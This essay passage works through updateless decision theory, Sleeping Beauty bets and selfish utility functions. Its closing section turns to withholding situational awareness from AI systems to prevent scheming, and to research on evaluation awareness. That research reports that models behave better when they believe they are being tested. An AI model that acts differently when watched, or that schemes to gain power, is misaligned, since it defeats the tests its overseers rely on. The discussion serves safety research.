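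Demski and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second try. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. Let q be the agent's probability that it presses red on the other try. Pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is above 2/3. With q = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. The agent would get $10 if it could press green on the first try and rewire itself to press green on the second, so it would want to modify itself.

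The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming policy coordination. Under this condition, if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. With policy coordination and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes it has no coordination problems, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

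In Demski and colleagues' third theorem, the agent has a better reason for its trust because it knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not what this will lead it to do. But the theorem requires a stricter form of fairness and severe limits on self-modification. Each modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also be certain that its separate choices fit together, and it must rate a future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. They compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

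All these theorems take the utility function and the prior as given. They apply equally to an agent with a terrible prior, which would see no reason to improve itself.

### Which prior?

A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second being, No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you are the kind of agent that would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so you should pay only if p is below about 33%. Meeting Omega doesn't change this calculation for an agent that never updates. Another commenter asks why such an agent should rely on the old p after learning which being it has met.

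One reply is that Omega alone is more probable than Omega with No-mega watching. That is true, but No-mega could also appear in worlds without Omega. A proponent of UDT can accept this and hold that paying is right for some priors and wrong for others. It is then hard to say which prior the agent should use.

An agent that adopts UDT partway through its life has to decide which prior to follow. In the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 essay by Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter imagines someone who isn't yet convinced by UDT but resolves that, if he ever is, he will follow the prior he has today. Once convinced, he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about UDT, and that only a historical accident prevented it. It isn't clear why he should stop at either age, and each step back gives him a prior based on less knowledge.

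Demski and colleagues say that the earliest beliefs of an agent with limited computing power are terrible. Such an agent starts out uncertain about mathematics as well as the world, and its beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to think. It would be foolish for the agent to follow the plans it would have made then.

They hope that an agent could avoid this by acting as if it had updated whenever that helps. Their example is a cheaper counterfactual mugging, in which you may have to pay $10 for a chance of $100. The coin has an unknown bias, and you first see some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and pay regardless. So the best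 policy uses a piece of evidence only when Omega's prediction depends on it.

More generally, a UDT agent behaves as if it had updated when its choice in one branch barely affects the value of the other branches or the probability of any branch. This is why it learns from the urn in the usual way but pays Omega. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend the result to agents that are uncertain about mathematics, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thinking alone.

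### Who computes the policy?

Even with a good prior, choosing a whole policy can take an impossible amount of computation. An agent with ten sensors that are each on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible observations. If it has two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with more than 300 digits. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that does the calculation once, before it receives any input, and then looks up its response, but this doesn't help if the agent can't finish the calculation. Dai describes his algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expects a real agent to use something cleverer. The obvious shortcut is to choose one response at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, but this brings back the problem with the red and green buttons.

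UDT also assumes that every instance arrives at the same policy, which may be false if some have more time or faster processors than others. Suppose the robot in North works out that it should pull with probability 1/2, but the slower robot in South runs out of time and falls back on a default. The robots never succeed if the default is to pull, and succeed half the time if it is to wait. Neither robot would have predicted this, since each assumed that the other would finish its calculation.

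A designer could give every instance the same computing budget, but that would waste time on instances with easier problems. Alternatively, the designer could keep only the definition of the agent's values the same across instances. Each could then decide in its own way and cooperate with the others as unrelated agents do. The utility function would stay fixed without a shared policy. However, nobody has shown that unrelated agents can cooperate in all the cases where UDT relies on identical instances.

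### In defence of updating

Some critics think that even an agent with unlimited computing power and a good prior should update. DiGiovanni defends agents that update and also count their choices as evidence of what their copies do, although such agents can accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

His example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of having been awake before. With convenient numbers, on Sunday she can take a bet that pays $17 on heads and costs $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that costs $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. The Sunday bet has an expected gain of $1.50. If she gives heads a probability of 1/3 on waking, and assumes that she will accept on both days if the coin landed tails, the second bet seems to be worth

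(1/3)·(−$19) + (2/3)·(2 × $6) ≈ $1.67

so she takes it too. On heads she then wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12. She is $2 worse off either way. Like the absent-minded driver, she has counted the second occasion twice.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* answers that Beauty should commit on Sunday to refuse the later bet, if she can. If she can't, she has to decide when she wakes, and by then she no longer has the Sunday perspective from which the combination looked bad. DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging. An agent should commit to paying if it can do so before the toss, but should refuse if it first hears of the offer after tails. He also thinks it would be strange to let our view of how likely a world is depend on our decision theory or on how selfish we are. He notes that a UDT agent's rule for updating its beliefs makes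 no difference to its choices.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni bases this on what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. On this view, your present and later selves are separate decision-makers, and what is rational for each depends on what that self knows. Forming an intention doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

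DiGiovanni considers a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if the driver predicts that he will pay once they reach the city. In the desert, the hitchhiker would be willing to set up a bomb that blows off his arm if he doesn't pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies with a story in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the harmless driver in the city. The driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks your later self doesn't either.

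The comparison omits that the driver's prediction was about you. If he predicted you well, your decision in the city and his decision in the desert both depend on how you reason, whereas your mother's reasoning played no part in the rescue. But DiGiovanni can reply that in the city you already know you were rescued. The disagreement is over whether a choice should take account of a prediction whose outcome you already know. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a compromise that keeps the updateless recommendations but explains them as cooperation with your past self.

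Another defence begins with the observation that updating has the same effect as a change in what the agent wants. Suppose an agent observes e, and from then on gives every world that is incompatible with e the same utility k, whatever happens there. If it keeps its prior, a policy is worth

P(e)·E[v | e, π] + (1 − P(e))·k

where E[v | e, π] is the expected utility of the policy given e. If the policy doesn't affect P(e), only this expected utility varies between policies, so the agent chooses exactly as an updating agent would. After tails, for example, the heads world counts for k whether or not Omega hands over $10,000 there.

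A defender of updating can accept this description but deny that the change is wrong. Once an agent learns which branch it is in or which copy it is, it may care less about the others, and its new concerns deserve the same respect as anyone else's. Stopping a later self from changing would then be a little like brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. The earlier self may not be persuaded, because it still cares about all the versions that might exist. If it expected to meet Omega, it would pay up to $4,950 to keep caring about them all.

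In the discussion under *SUDT*, the essay's author grants that updating can be described as a change of utility but gives two reasons for rejecting the change. First, when he imagines being in a merely possible world and able to influence the real one, he finds he would still care what happens in the real one. Second, the equivalence fails if the agent's choice determines whether it exists to observe e. P(e) then depends on the policy, so k affects the decision, and the agent needs a value for worlds where it doesn't exist, written U(w,∅) earlier. The idea of updating doesn't determine that value.

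DiGiovanni worries that people apply UDT even where no earlier self existed who could have wanted the commitment. The two robots could be such a case, if a designer built them and switched them on in their rooms. In that case, only the designer could have chosen a policy for both robots. A designer who wants the North lamp lit has a reason to build robots that follow the best joint policy, whether or not the robots have their own reason to adopt it.

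## Can an agent that cares about itself keep that concern fixed?

A joint policy suits the two robots because both want the North lamp lit. If each wanted its own lamp lit, they would have no shared v(w) for the policy to maximise. Yet most people care more about themselves than about others. Could any fixed utility function express this kind of concern?

*Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to design a selfish agent. An observation-based agent, such as AIXI, values its own inputs. A fixed-description agent values what happens in the world, and its utility function contains a description detailed enough to pick out the agent. A narrowing agent also values what happens in the world. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Dai thinks building selfish AI systems would probably be a bad idea, but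 he hopes the designs can help explain human selfishness.

Only the fixed-description agent is reflectively stable. Its utility function has the form v(w), so its observations never change what it wants, and if it chooses its policy in advance, it has no reason of its own to rewrite itself. An observation-based agent would want to rewrite itself before someone copied it, to stop the copy that chooses from taking 1 unit when the other copy could have had 2. Dai also says that observation-based and narrowing agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Some commenters doubt that AIXI would refuse, though the copying case doesn't depend on this. A simplified AIXI with one program for heads and one for tails does refuse, but the real one considers many programs that fit tails, and it is unclear how anyone would explain Omega's rules to it.

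### Freezing and rewinding

To see why a narrowing agent would want to change, imagine identical agents in four rooms. Rooms 1 and 2 have red walls, and rooms 3 and 4 have blue ones. The agent in room 1 notices the colour of its walls and then reads the number on its door. At each stage it compares three ways of handing out pleasure:

| What the agent in room 1 has seen | Whom it cares about | 3 units to room 1 | 2 units to each red room | 1.5 units to every room |
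|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four agents | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Red walls | The agents in rooms 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Red walls and the number 1 | Itself | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The agent first wants something for every room, then favours the red rooms, and finally wants everything for itself. If it could rewrite itself before seeing anything, it would delete the rule that narrows its concern. If it could first do so only after seeing the walls, it would stop narrowing there and keep caring about rooms 1 and 2. Either way, it would become an agent with a fixed v(w) and would go on caring about the people it cared about when it rewrote itself. Dai calls this freezing one's values.

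Alternatively, an agent could rewind its values to what they were before some observation changed them. An AI system that judges changes by its present values would never do this. After seeing the red walls, for example, it would expect its rewound self to choose 1.5 units for every room, which it now values at 3, when it could have had 4. But Dai thinks people rely on something mysterious, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", rather than judging changes by their present values. This might lead someone to conclude that letting observations change her values was a mistake she should undo. If she rewound her values to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

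Dai also mentions the option of changing nothing. A person could keep a way of deciding that looks irrational by these standards because she values having one that isn't too alien. He doesn't know which of the three options is right.

Rewinding makes sense only if there is an impartial state to go back to. Narrowing agents have one by definition, but people may not. A commenter sketches an account from developmental psychology in which an infant first forms the concept of a person, then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it catches other people's emotions. If this is right, rewinding a person's values far enough would leave her with no concern for anyone, including herself.

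Another commenter asks whether human values are selfish at all. People may instead tacitly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Someone who gave up that assumption would be correcting a belief and could keep the same values. However, the commenter suspects that deciding which description of people is correct already involves a moral judgement.

### Descriptions and pointers

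According to Dai, the fixed-description design can't explain human selfishness directly, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves. People might have started as observation-based or narrowing agents and then turned themselves into fixed-description agents.

Nesov replies that a person doesn't need a description because she can point to herself. A goal about "this individual" works because it is stored in the individual it refers to. He adds that a person's past brain state can serve as a definition of her, since she can learn about it from her memories and from accounts of how she behaved.

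An agent can follow such a pointer every time it consults its goal, as the robot that wanted "my lamp" lit did, or it can follow the pointer once and store the description it finds, such as "the robot that was in North on Monday morning". Only a stored description gives the agent a fixed v(w). So Nesov explains how an agent could acquire a fixed description of itself without starting with one, but the agent would still eventually have to stop following the pointer.

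Pointers do have an advantage over descriptions. The discussion compares two ways of caring about what another person wants. You can build an estimate of her wishes into your own utility function, or you can include a pointer to them. If you discover that your estimate was wrong, the pointer still directs you to her actual wishes, while the built-in estimate leaves you pursuing the wrong ones. Descriptions of oneself can go wrong too. A robot that identifies itself as "the robot with the scratched arm" will lose interest in itself if someone polishes the scratch away, and may start looking after another robot whose arm has just been scratched.

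An agent can also have a fixed goal about another individual. Two examples from the discussion are an agent that travels in the backpack of the person it cares about and one that works for her over the Internet. If she and the agent store the same v(w), they want exactly the same worlds, even though she is selfish and the agent is devoted to her. The utility function alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent is selfish or devoted to someone else.

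Copying a fixed-description agent creates a problem because both copies store the same v(w). If the description covers the agent's program and its memories up to the copying, it fits both copies. Each copy then cares about both, and they agree that the chooser should give the other copy 2 units instead of taking 1. This removes the conflict, but neither copy has a special concern for itself any longer. If the description instead mentions the serial number on one body, both copies care only about the copy with that number, so the other copy acts only for its twin's benefit.

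A cleverer description wouldn't help. Copies that are selfish towards each other want opposite outcomes, like the robots that each wanted its own lamp lit, so no single v(w) can match both copies' preferences. Someone could give each copy a different serial number and make it care only about the copy with that number, but then the copies would no longer store the same goal. The original agent would also want to prevent this change if its description fitted both copies, because its v(w) ranks 2 units for the other copy above 1 unit for the copy making the choice.

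A similar difficulty arises when an observer tries to work out what an object wants. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, studies worlds like the Game of Life, in which any pattern of cells in a particular place counts as a structure. Each possible utility function u is a hypothesis about the structure, and Bayes' theorem gives its probability:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u)·P(u) / P(structure)

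P(structure | u) is the probability that someone who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. The prior P(u) is higher for simpler functions.

If the same pattern appears twice in the same place at different times, this calculation gives both occurrences the same utility functions. Each function applies to the whole history of the world, so neither occurrence could have preferences about its own happiness without also having them about the other's. Oesterheld therefore adds the time step to the data, so the two occurrences can have different functions. He also considers keeping one function and applying it only to history from each occurrence onward, but objects that the past may depend on what an agent does now, as in Newcomb's problem.

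Adding the time step works for an observer who can see the whole history. But the structure consists of the same cells on both occasions, so it doesn't contain the time step. An agent would first have to find out which time step it was in to act on its own utility function.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the problem of shared formulas with two nationalists. Both believe "my country right or wrong", but they live in different countries and so want different things. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, they would no longer be identical. Armstrong's theory determines what identical agents should do, given how much they care about one another, without assigning a probability to an agent being any particular one of them.

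His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which DiGiovanni's bets also used. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, and if it lands tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is, and after tails a drug makes her forget Monday before she wakes on Tuesday. An "incubator" version has no Beauty on Sunday. Instead, a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, each in an identical room.

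Philosophers disagree about how probable Beauty should consider heads when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. Thirders say 1/3, because she could be in any of three situations that feel the same to her: Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, a thirder's probability of heads rises to 1/2 and a halfer's to 2/3. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the coin would land heads in half of the experiments but only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

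Nor can we settle it by watching what Beauty does. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A thirder who follows causal decision theory treats each purchase separately and values it at

(1/3)(−x) + (2/3)(1 − x) = 2/3 − x

A halfer who follows evidential decision theory expects to buy twice if the coin landed tails. If she cares about both awakenings, she values buying at

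(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)·2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

Both would pay up to £2/3. Armstrong therefore relies only on what both sides accept: the coin is fair, the awakenings are identical, and Beauty has a particular utility function.

He starts with a Beauty who cares only about an impersonal cause and gives all her winnings to it. On Sunday she knows that her later selves will all make the same decision, since they can't tell the awakenings apart. Buying at £x therefore costs the cause £x on heads and earns it £2(1 − x) on tails. This is the halfer's second formula again, so on Sunday she wants her later selves to buy below £2/3 and refuse above it.

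To make them do so, Armstrong uses a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, under which an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. The drug erases only Beauty's memory of Monday, so she can commit herself on Sunday, but she couldn't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, has the same limit of £2/3, because tails produces two gains. But suppose that Beauty treats her awakenings as separate people and wants to maximise their average wellbeing. Two gains of 1 − x have an average of 1 − x, so buying is worth

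(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and her limit is £1/2. The same principle of consistency then commits her later selves to this limit.

The average depends on whom she includes. If she also cares about n other people, whom the coupon doesn't affect, her limit in pounds becomes

x = 2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

This is 50p when n is 0, 57p when n is 1 and 65p when n is 10, and it approaches 67p as n grows. Armstrong compares this dependence on n to a well-known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities depend on which observers they count as like themselves.

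In the incubator version, nobody existed on Sunday to make a commitment, so Armstrong needs a second principle, the irrelevance of outside details. If two problems give identical agents the same choices with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way, however the problems came about. The people in the incubator should therefore act as if they were copies of an earlier Beauty. Armstrong supports this by imagining a Beauty who has forgotten everything before Monday but kept her knowledge and preferences. She would have no reason to buy back her old memories just for the decision. DiGiovanni, who thinks a commitment matters only if someone was there to make it, could object to this step.

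### Beauty and Snow White

Selfish awakenings want different things, so Armstrong's principle about commitments doesn't apply to them. He relies instead on the irrelevance of inside details, the principle that agents should make the same choices in two situations if both allow the same combinations of choices and each combination is worth the same to each agent in both. Identical agents always act alike, so the only combinations that matter here are those in which everyone buys or nobody does. A causal decision theorist may object that Beauty's choice doesn't cause anyone else's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would want everyone to follow the principle, so they can think of it as a deal.

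It is also unclear what a selfish agent values. It must care about its near future, since otherwise it could hardly make decisions, but its concern could extend further in more than one way. To distinguish these possibilities, Armstrong calls the two people the incubator can create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names. On heads, the incubator creates one or the other with equal probability, and on tails it creates both.

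If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about Beauty, and a world with only Snow White in it is worth 0 to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she likewise ignores Snow White when both exist, but when Snow White exists alone, Beauty cares about her as she would about herself. Armstrong treats these as definitions, leaving open which of them is right about personal identity. If everyone who exists buys the coupon for £x, the outcomes are worth this much to Beauty:

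| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest acceptable price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

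A psychologically selfish Beauty values every world as an average utilitarian does, so the principle of irrelevance of inside details gives her the same limit of £1/2. If she is physically selfish, buying is always worth half as much to her as to a total utilitarian. Halving a utility function doesn't change any choices, so the same principle gives her a limit of £2/3.

The factor of two does matter when an agent has mixed motives. Combining the total utilitarian's values with those of a psychologically selfish Beauty gives a limit of 60p, while combining them with those of a physically selfish Beauty gives 57p.

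Anthropic decision theory, the general form of Armstrong's proposal, extends this reasoning to agents who are not identical. A "linking" is a restriction on what two agents jointly do, for example that they will make the same choice. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent follows the theory if it adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the coin's ordinary probabilities.

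For example, two Beauties who care about the same cause might each have a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it 5p more. Whatever they think of the colour, both buy below £2/3 and both refuse above £2/3 plus 5p, so the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming at these prices, but not at prices in between. The theory is also incomplete when agents want different things, since it has no rule for dividing what they gain by cooperating.

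### Advice from a gnome

An earlier version of Armstrong's paper gave all selfish agents a limit of £1/2, on the grounds that they value their winnings as average utilitarians do. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, the pseudonymous Beluga (2014) used an imaginary gnome to argue that the limit should be £2/3.

Suppose that each of the incubator's two rooms has contained a gnome since before the coin toss. If a person appears, the gnome in that room adopts the person's goal. Someone appears in a given room half the time on heads and every time on tails, so a gnome that sees a person should give tails a probability of

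(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The gnome therefore advises a selfish person to pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. The gnome would have existed whichever way the coin landed, so it has only updated on ordinary evidence. Beluga sees no reason for the person to ignore its advice.

The difficulty is that gnomes give other people bad advice. If the person is a total utilitarian, the gnome calculates

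(1/3)(−x) + (2/3)·2(1 − x)

and recommends paying up to 4/5, although total utilitarians do best with a limit of 2/3. A commenter traces the mistake to the gnome in the empty room. A total utilitarian wants people to do well even in worlds where she doesn't exist, but a gnome without a person has no goal and so ignores the money that the person in the other room may lose. A selfish person doesn't care about that money either, which is why the gnome's advice suits her.

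Another comment changes the gnome's instructions, so that a gnome in an empty room adopts the goal of the nearest person. On heads, a purchase then counts as a loss for both gnomes. Each gnome values buying at

(1/4)(−x) + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and recommends a limit of 1/2. So gnomes can't tell us which kind of selfishness is correct. Their advice depends on how they value worlds without their own person, just as Beauty's limit depends on how she values a world with only Snow White in it.

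The 0 in the table is the value U(w,∅). A physically selfish Beauty could replace it with any other number and still pay up to £2/3, because the replacement changes the expected utility of buying and refusing by the same amount. The number would matter only if her choice affected whether she existed.

### Changing the definition

Armstrong thinks the confusion over these cases shows that selfishness "is not a stable concept". He says an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would be motivated to do so. He doesn't prove this, but we can test it with the coupon.

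Suppose Beauty cares equally on Sunday about all her later selves, and the coupon costs 60p. Buying is worth £1 − 90p = 10p to her. If her later selves will be psychologically selfish, they will refuse, so she has a reason to change them. If they will be physically selfish, they will buy, and the coupon gives her no reason to interfere. She would still want to change physically selfish selves before a case like Dai's, where only one of them chooses. If both had to make this choice and knew they would choose alike, each would give the other 2 units. Armstrong's principles therefore remove the conflict between selfish copies in the same position, but not when one copy knows that it alone is choosing.

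Psychological selfishness has a further problem. A commenter on Beluga's essay points out that a selfish person who averages over everyone she might be can change her limit when she learns which room she is in, although the rooms don't affect the payoffs. The same can happen when Beauty learns her name. Before that, she values the coupon at 50p. Once she knows she is Beauty, she can rule out the world that contains only Snow White. If she updates in the usual way, tails becomes twice as likely as heads and her limit rises to 67p. Learning that she was Snow White would have had the same effect.

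A trader could exploit this. Before Beauty learns her name, she would accept 60p to promise to pay £1 on tails. Afterwards, she would pay 65p for a coupon that covers the promise. She loses 5p however the coin landed. To avoid this, she must keep counting the world with only Snow White in it, even though she knows she isn't Snow White. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't have this problem, because her limit is £2/3 both before and after she learns her name.

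Psychological selfishness also has a problem if Beauty identifies with everyone who has the same memories and evidence. Suppose there are 100 copies of her. Someone tosses a fair coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. A copy that hears "heads" can pay £x for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. If she averages over the copies that heard "heads", she gains £(1 − x) on heads and loses £x on tails, so she will pay at most 50p, even though the report is right 99% of the time. If she averages over all 100 copies, she will pay up to 99p, which is sensible. But then she also cares about copies that heard something different, which makes her less selfish.

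Defenders of psychological selfishness can point to how we treat other people. If you learned that your friend was a perfect copy of someone who had never existed, you would probably go on treating him as your friend. It would be odd to apply a stricter standard to yourself. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly suggested that a person's future self is whoever continues her most closely. But this idea doesn't clearly settle who the future self is when two people continue her equally closely, and it is hard to see why Beauty should care about Snow White only in worlds where Beauty doesn't exist.

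Beluga also gives an egoist's argument for the lower price. The egoist doesn't care about whoever would have been in his room if the coin had landed the other way, since sharing a room doesn't make that person him. He would pay in counterfactual mugging because he shares a past self with the person who receives the money, but people in the incubator have no past. He concludes that he should decide as an average utilitarian would. The reply in the discussion is that he doesn't know how the coin landed, so he has to care about someone in each world he might be in. If he knows his room, each world has only one such person, which leads to a limit of 2/3.

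One can also reject Armstrong's claim that selfishness is unstable. On this view, the word "selfish" is ambiguous, but each definition gives a consistent utility function once we specify how an agent values worlds where it doesn't exist, so an agent that uses only one definition need not be unstable. For instance, a physically selfish Snow White who has learned her name can store the goal "Snow White's money". This is a fixed v(w), so she has no reason of her own to replace it. In the incubator, no earlier self existed who could have wanted her to be different.

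Even an agent that foresees a conflict between its copies might keep its goal. Changing it might lose the agent more than the half unit it would gain in Dai's case, or the copies might be able to make a binding agreement and cooperate while remaining selfish. The agent might also value being selfish, or want each copy to be free to follow its own preferences. But to have either preference before the copying, the agent must care about what kind of agents its copies are, not only about how much pleasure they get.

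Armstrong would start from an agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them. This reverses the usual order, which is to decide who counts as the same person and then derive what a selfish agent wants.

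## What follows if an AI system is deliberately kept ignorant of its position?

A drug keeps Sleeping Beauty from knowing her position, and identical rooms keep the two robots from knowing theirs. A designer could also withhold this information from an AI system as a safety measure. Researchers call a system's knowledge of its own circumstances situational awareness. One proposal divides it into a world-model, which could in principle cover the whole history of the universe, and indexical information about where and when the system is. The designer would make the world-model as good as possible while keeping the system very uncertain, or even mistaken, about its position.

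Keeping a system ignorant of its position is meant to prevent scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. If acting on a goal often requires knowing what one's commands will affect, a competent schemer needs more than a good world-model. It would also need to know, for instance, whether it was in a simulated test, where seizing power would gain it nothing. Developers are unlikely to accept a worse world-model, because their competitors would then have more capable systems. They might be more willing to withhold the system's position, since a system can prove a theorem without knowing what day it is. Language models also learn mostly from text that is the same wherever anyone reads it, whereas an animal starts with its own body and surroundings.

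However, many tasks reveal a lot about the system's position. Someone who wants help with a publicity campaign has to describe the product, which shows roughly where in the world the campaign will appear. The system still wouldn't know which computer it was running on, so it would struggle to take control of that computer, but it could use the campaign to influence people. A company could remove the details from its request, but it would probably get a worse campaign.

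A system that can't locate itself could also serve a harmful user. Suppose someone removes the safeguards from a publicly available model and asks it to take over the world for him. The system has no "I", but the user tells it whom to put in charge, and to everyone else the result looks the same as if the system had acted for itself. Someone could also restore the missing information about the system's position. The critic who raises this objection accepts that it also applies to much other technical safety work. Withholding position doesn't prevent misuse, but it could still make it harder for a system to pursue its own goals.

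### A factory that may not be real

Ignorance can change what an agent does without changing what it wants. Suppose a controller has the impersonal goal that the world use as little electricity as possible. It doesn't know whether it is running a real factory or a simulation of one. It can start a cleaning cycle for the boiler, which saves g units of electricity if the factory is real. In the simulation there is no boiler to clean, and computing the cycle uses up l units. If p is the controller's credence that the factory is real, then

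EU(clean) − EU(leave) = p·g − (1 − p)·l

and it should clean the boiler if

p > l/(g + l)

With g = 30 and l = 10, for example, it should clean if p is above 1/4.

Suppose the controller starts with p = 1/2, and its sensor readings are unusually smooth in 80% of simulations and 20% of real factories. After smooth readings, p falls to 0.2 and cleaning is worth −2, so the controller leaves the boiler alone. After ordinary readings, p rises to 0.8 and cleaning is worth 22, so it cleans. The controller's values, v(w), are the same in both cases, so different behaviour in different contexts doesn't by itself show different values.

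The designer could try to find out what the controller values by truthfully telling it that the factory is real, but this works only if the controller believes the designer. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar difficulty with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training in an isolated setting. The system may not trust them. A designer who had deliberately misled the system about its position would have given it good reason to doubt what it was told.

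The controller's choice can also depend on how many simulations there are. Suppose the real factory and n simulations all exist, and every controller receives the same readings. If each gives equal credence to every position, p is 1/(n + 1), and the condition for cleaning becomes

g > n·l

Choosing a policy in advance gives the same answer, because cleaning everywhere saves g once and loses l in each of the n simulations. If g = 30 and l = 10, the controllers clean with two simulations but not with four. The designer can therefore change what happens in the real factory just by running more simulations.

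Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether there is one real factory or four simulations. The policy of cleaning is worth (1/2)·30 − (1/2)·40 = −5, so the designer would want the controllers not to clean. A controller that assigns credences as thirders do sets p at 1/5 and does not clean. But a halfer that considers only the effects of its own choice expects cleaning to be worth 10, so it cleans. To predict what a system will do when it is ignorant of its position, a designer therefore has to know its goal, its decision theory and how it assigns self-locating credences.

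### Can language models tell tests from real use?

The proposal also requires that the system not work out its position for itself. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to distinguish a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 included short excerpts that models had to classify as tests or real use. A later benchmark tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5.

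*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that leading models do better than chance at telling whether a transcript comes from a test, though the best one did worse than a simple human baseline. These results are for an older generation of models. *EvalDetectBench* has newer transcripts, including tests that developers use on current systems. It also corrects for a flaw in such benchmarks, where knowing which model wrote a transcript can reveal whether it comes from a test.

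Other researchers look for the distinction inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could tell test prompts from real ones even though nobody had explicitly trained the models to distinguish them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale.

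These results don't quite show that the models have self-locating beliefs. A model could represent the fact that a text looks like a test without concluding that it is being tested, just as someone can recognise an exam paper without thinking they are sitting the exam. A model's ability to sort transcripts doesn't show such beliefs either, because the model is judging a conversation it isn't taking part in.

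Better evidence comes from models that say they are being tested. The developers of Beam, a language model, used another model to count such statements. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam made them about as often in the developers' evaluations as in deployment, except in an evaluation that tried to get it to break its rules. This suggests that most of the evaluations were reasonably realistic. But the developers point out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

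Awareness of a test can also affect behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites evaluations for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested. Removing this reasoning could increase covert actions. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model's belief about where it is, as the controller's choice about the boiler does. But a model can also recognise a test and behave as usual. For example, if computing the cleaning cycle used no electricity, the controller would start it at any credence above zero.

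Developers can't keep a language model ignorant of its position just by not telling it. They would also have to make their tests look like real use.

### Do stated preferences hold across contexts?

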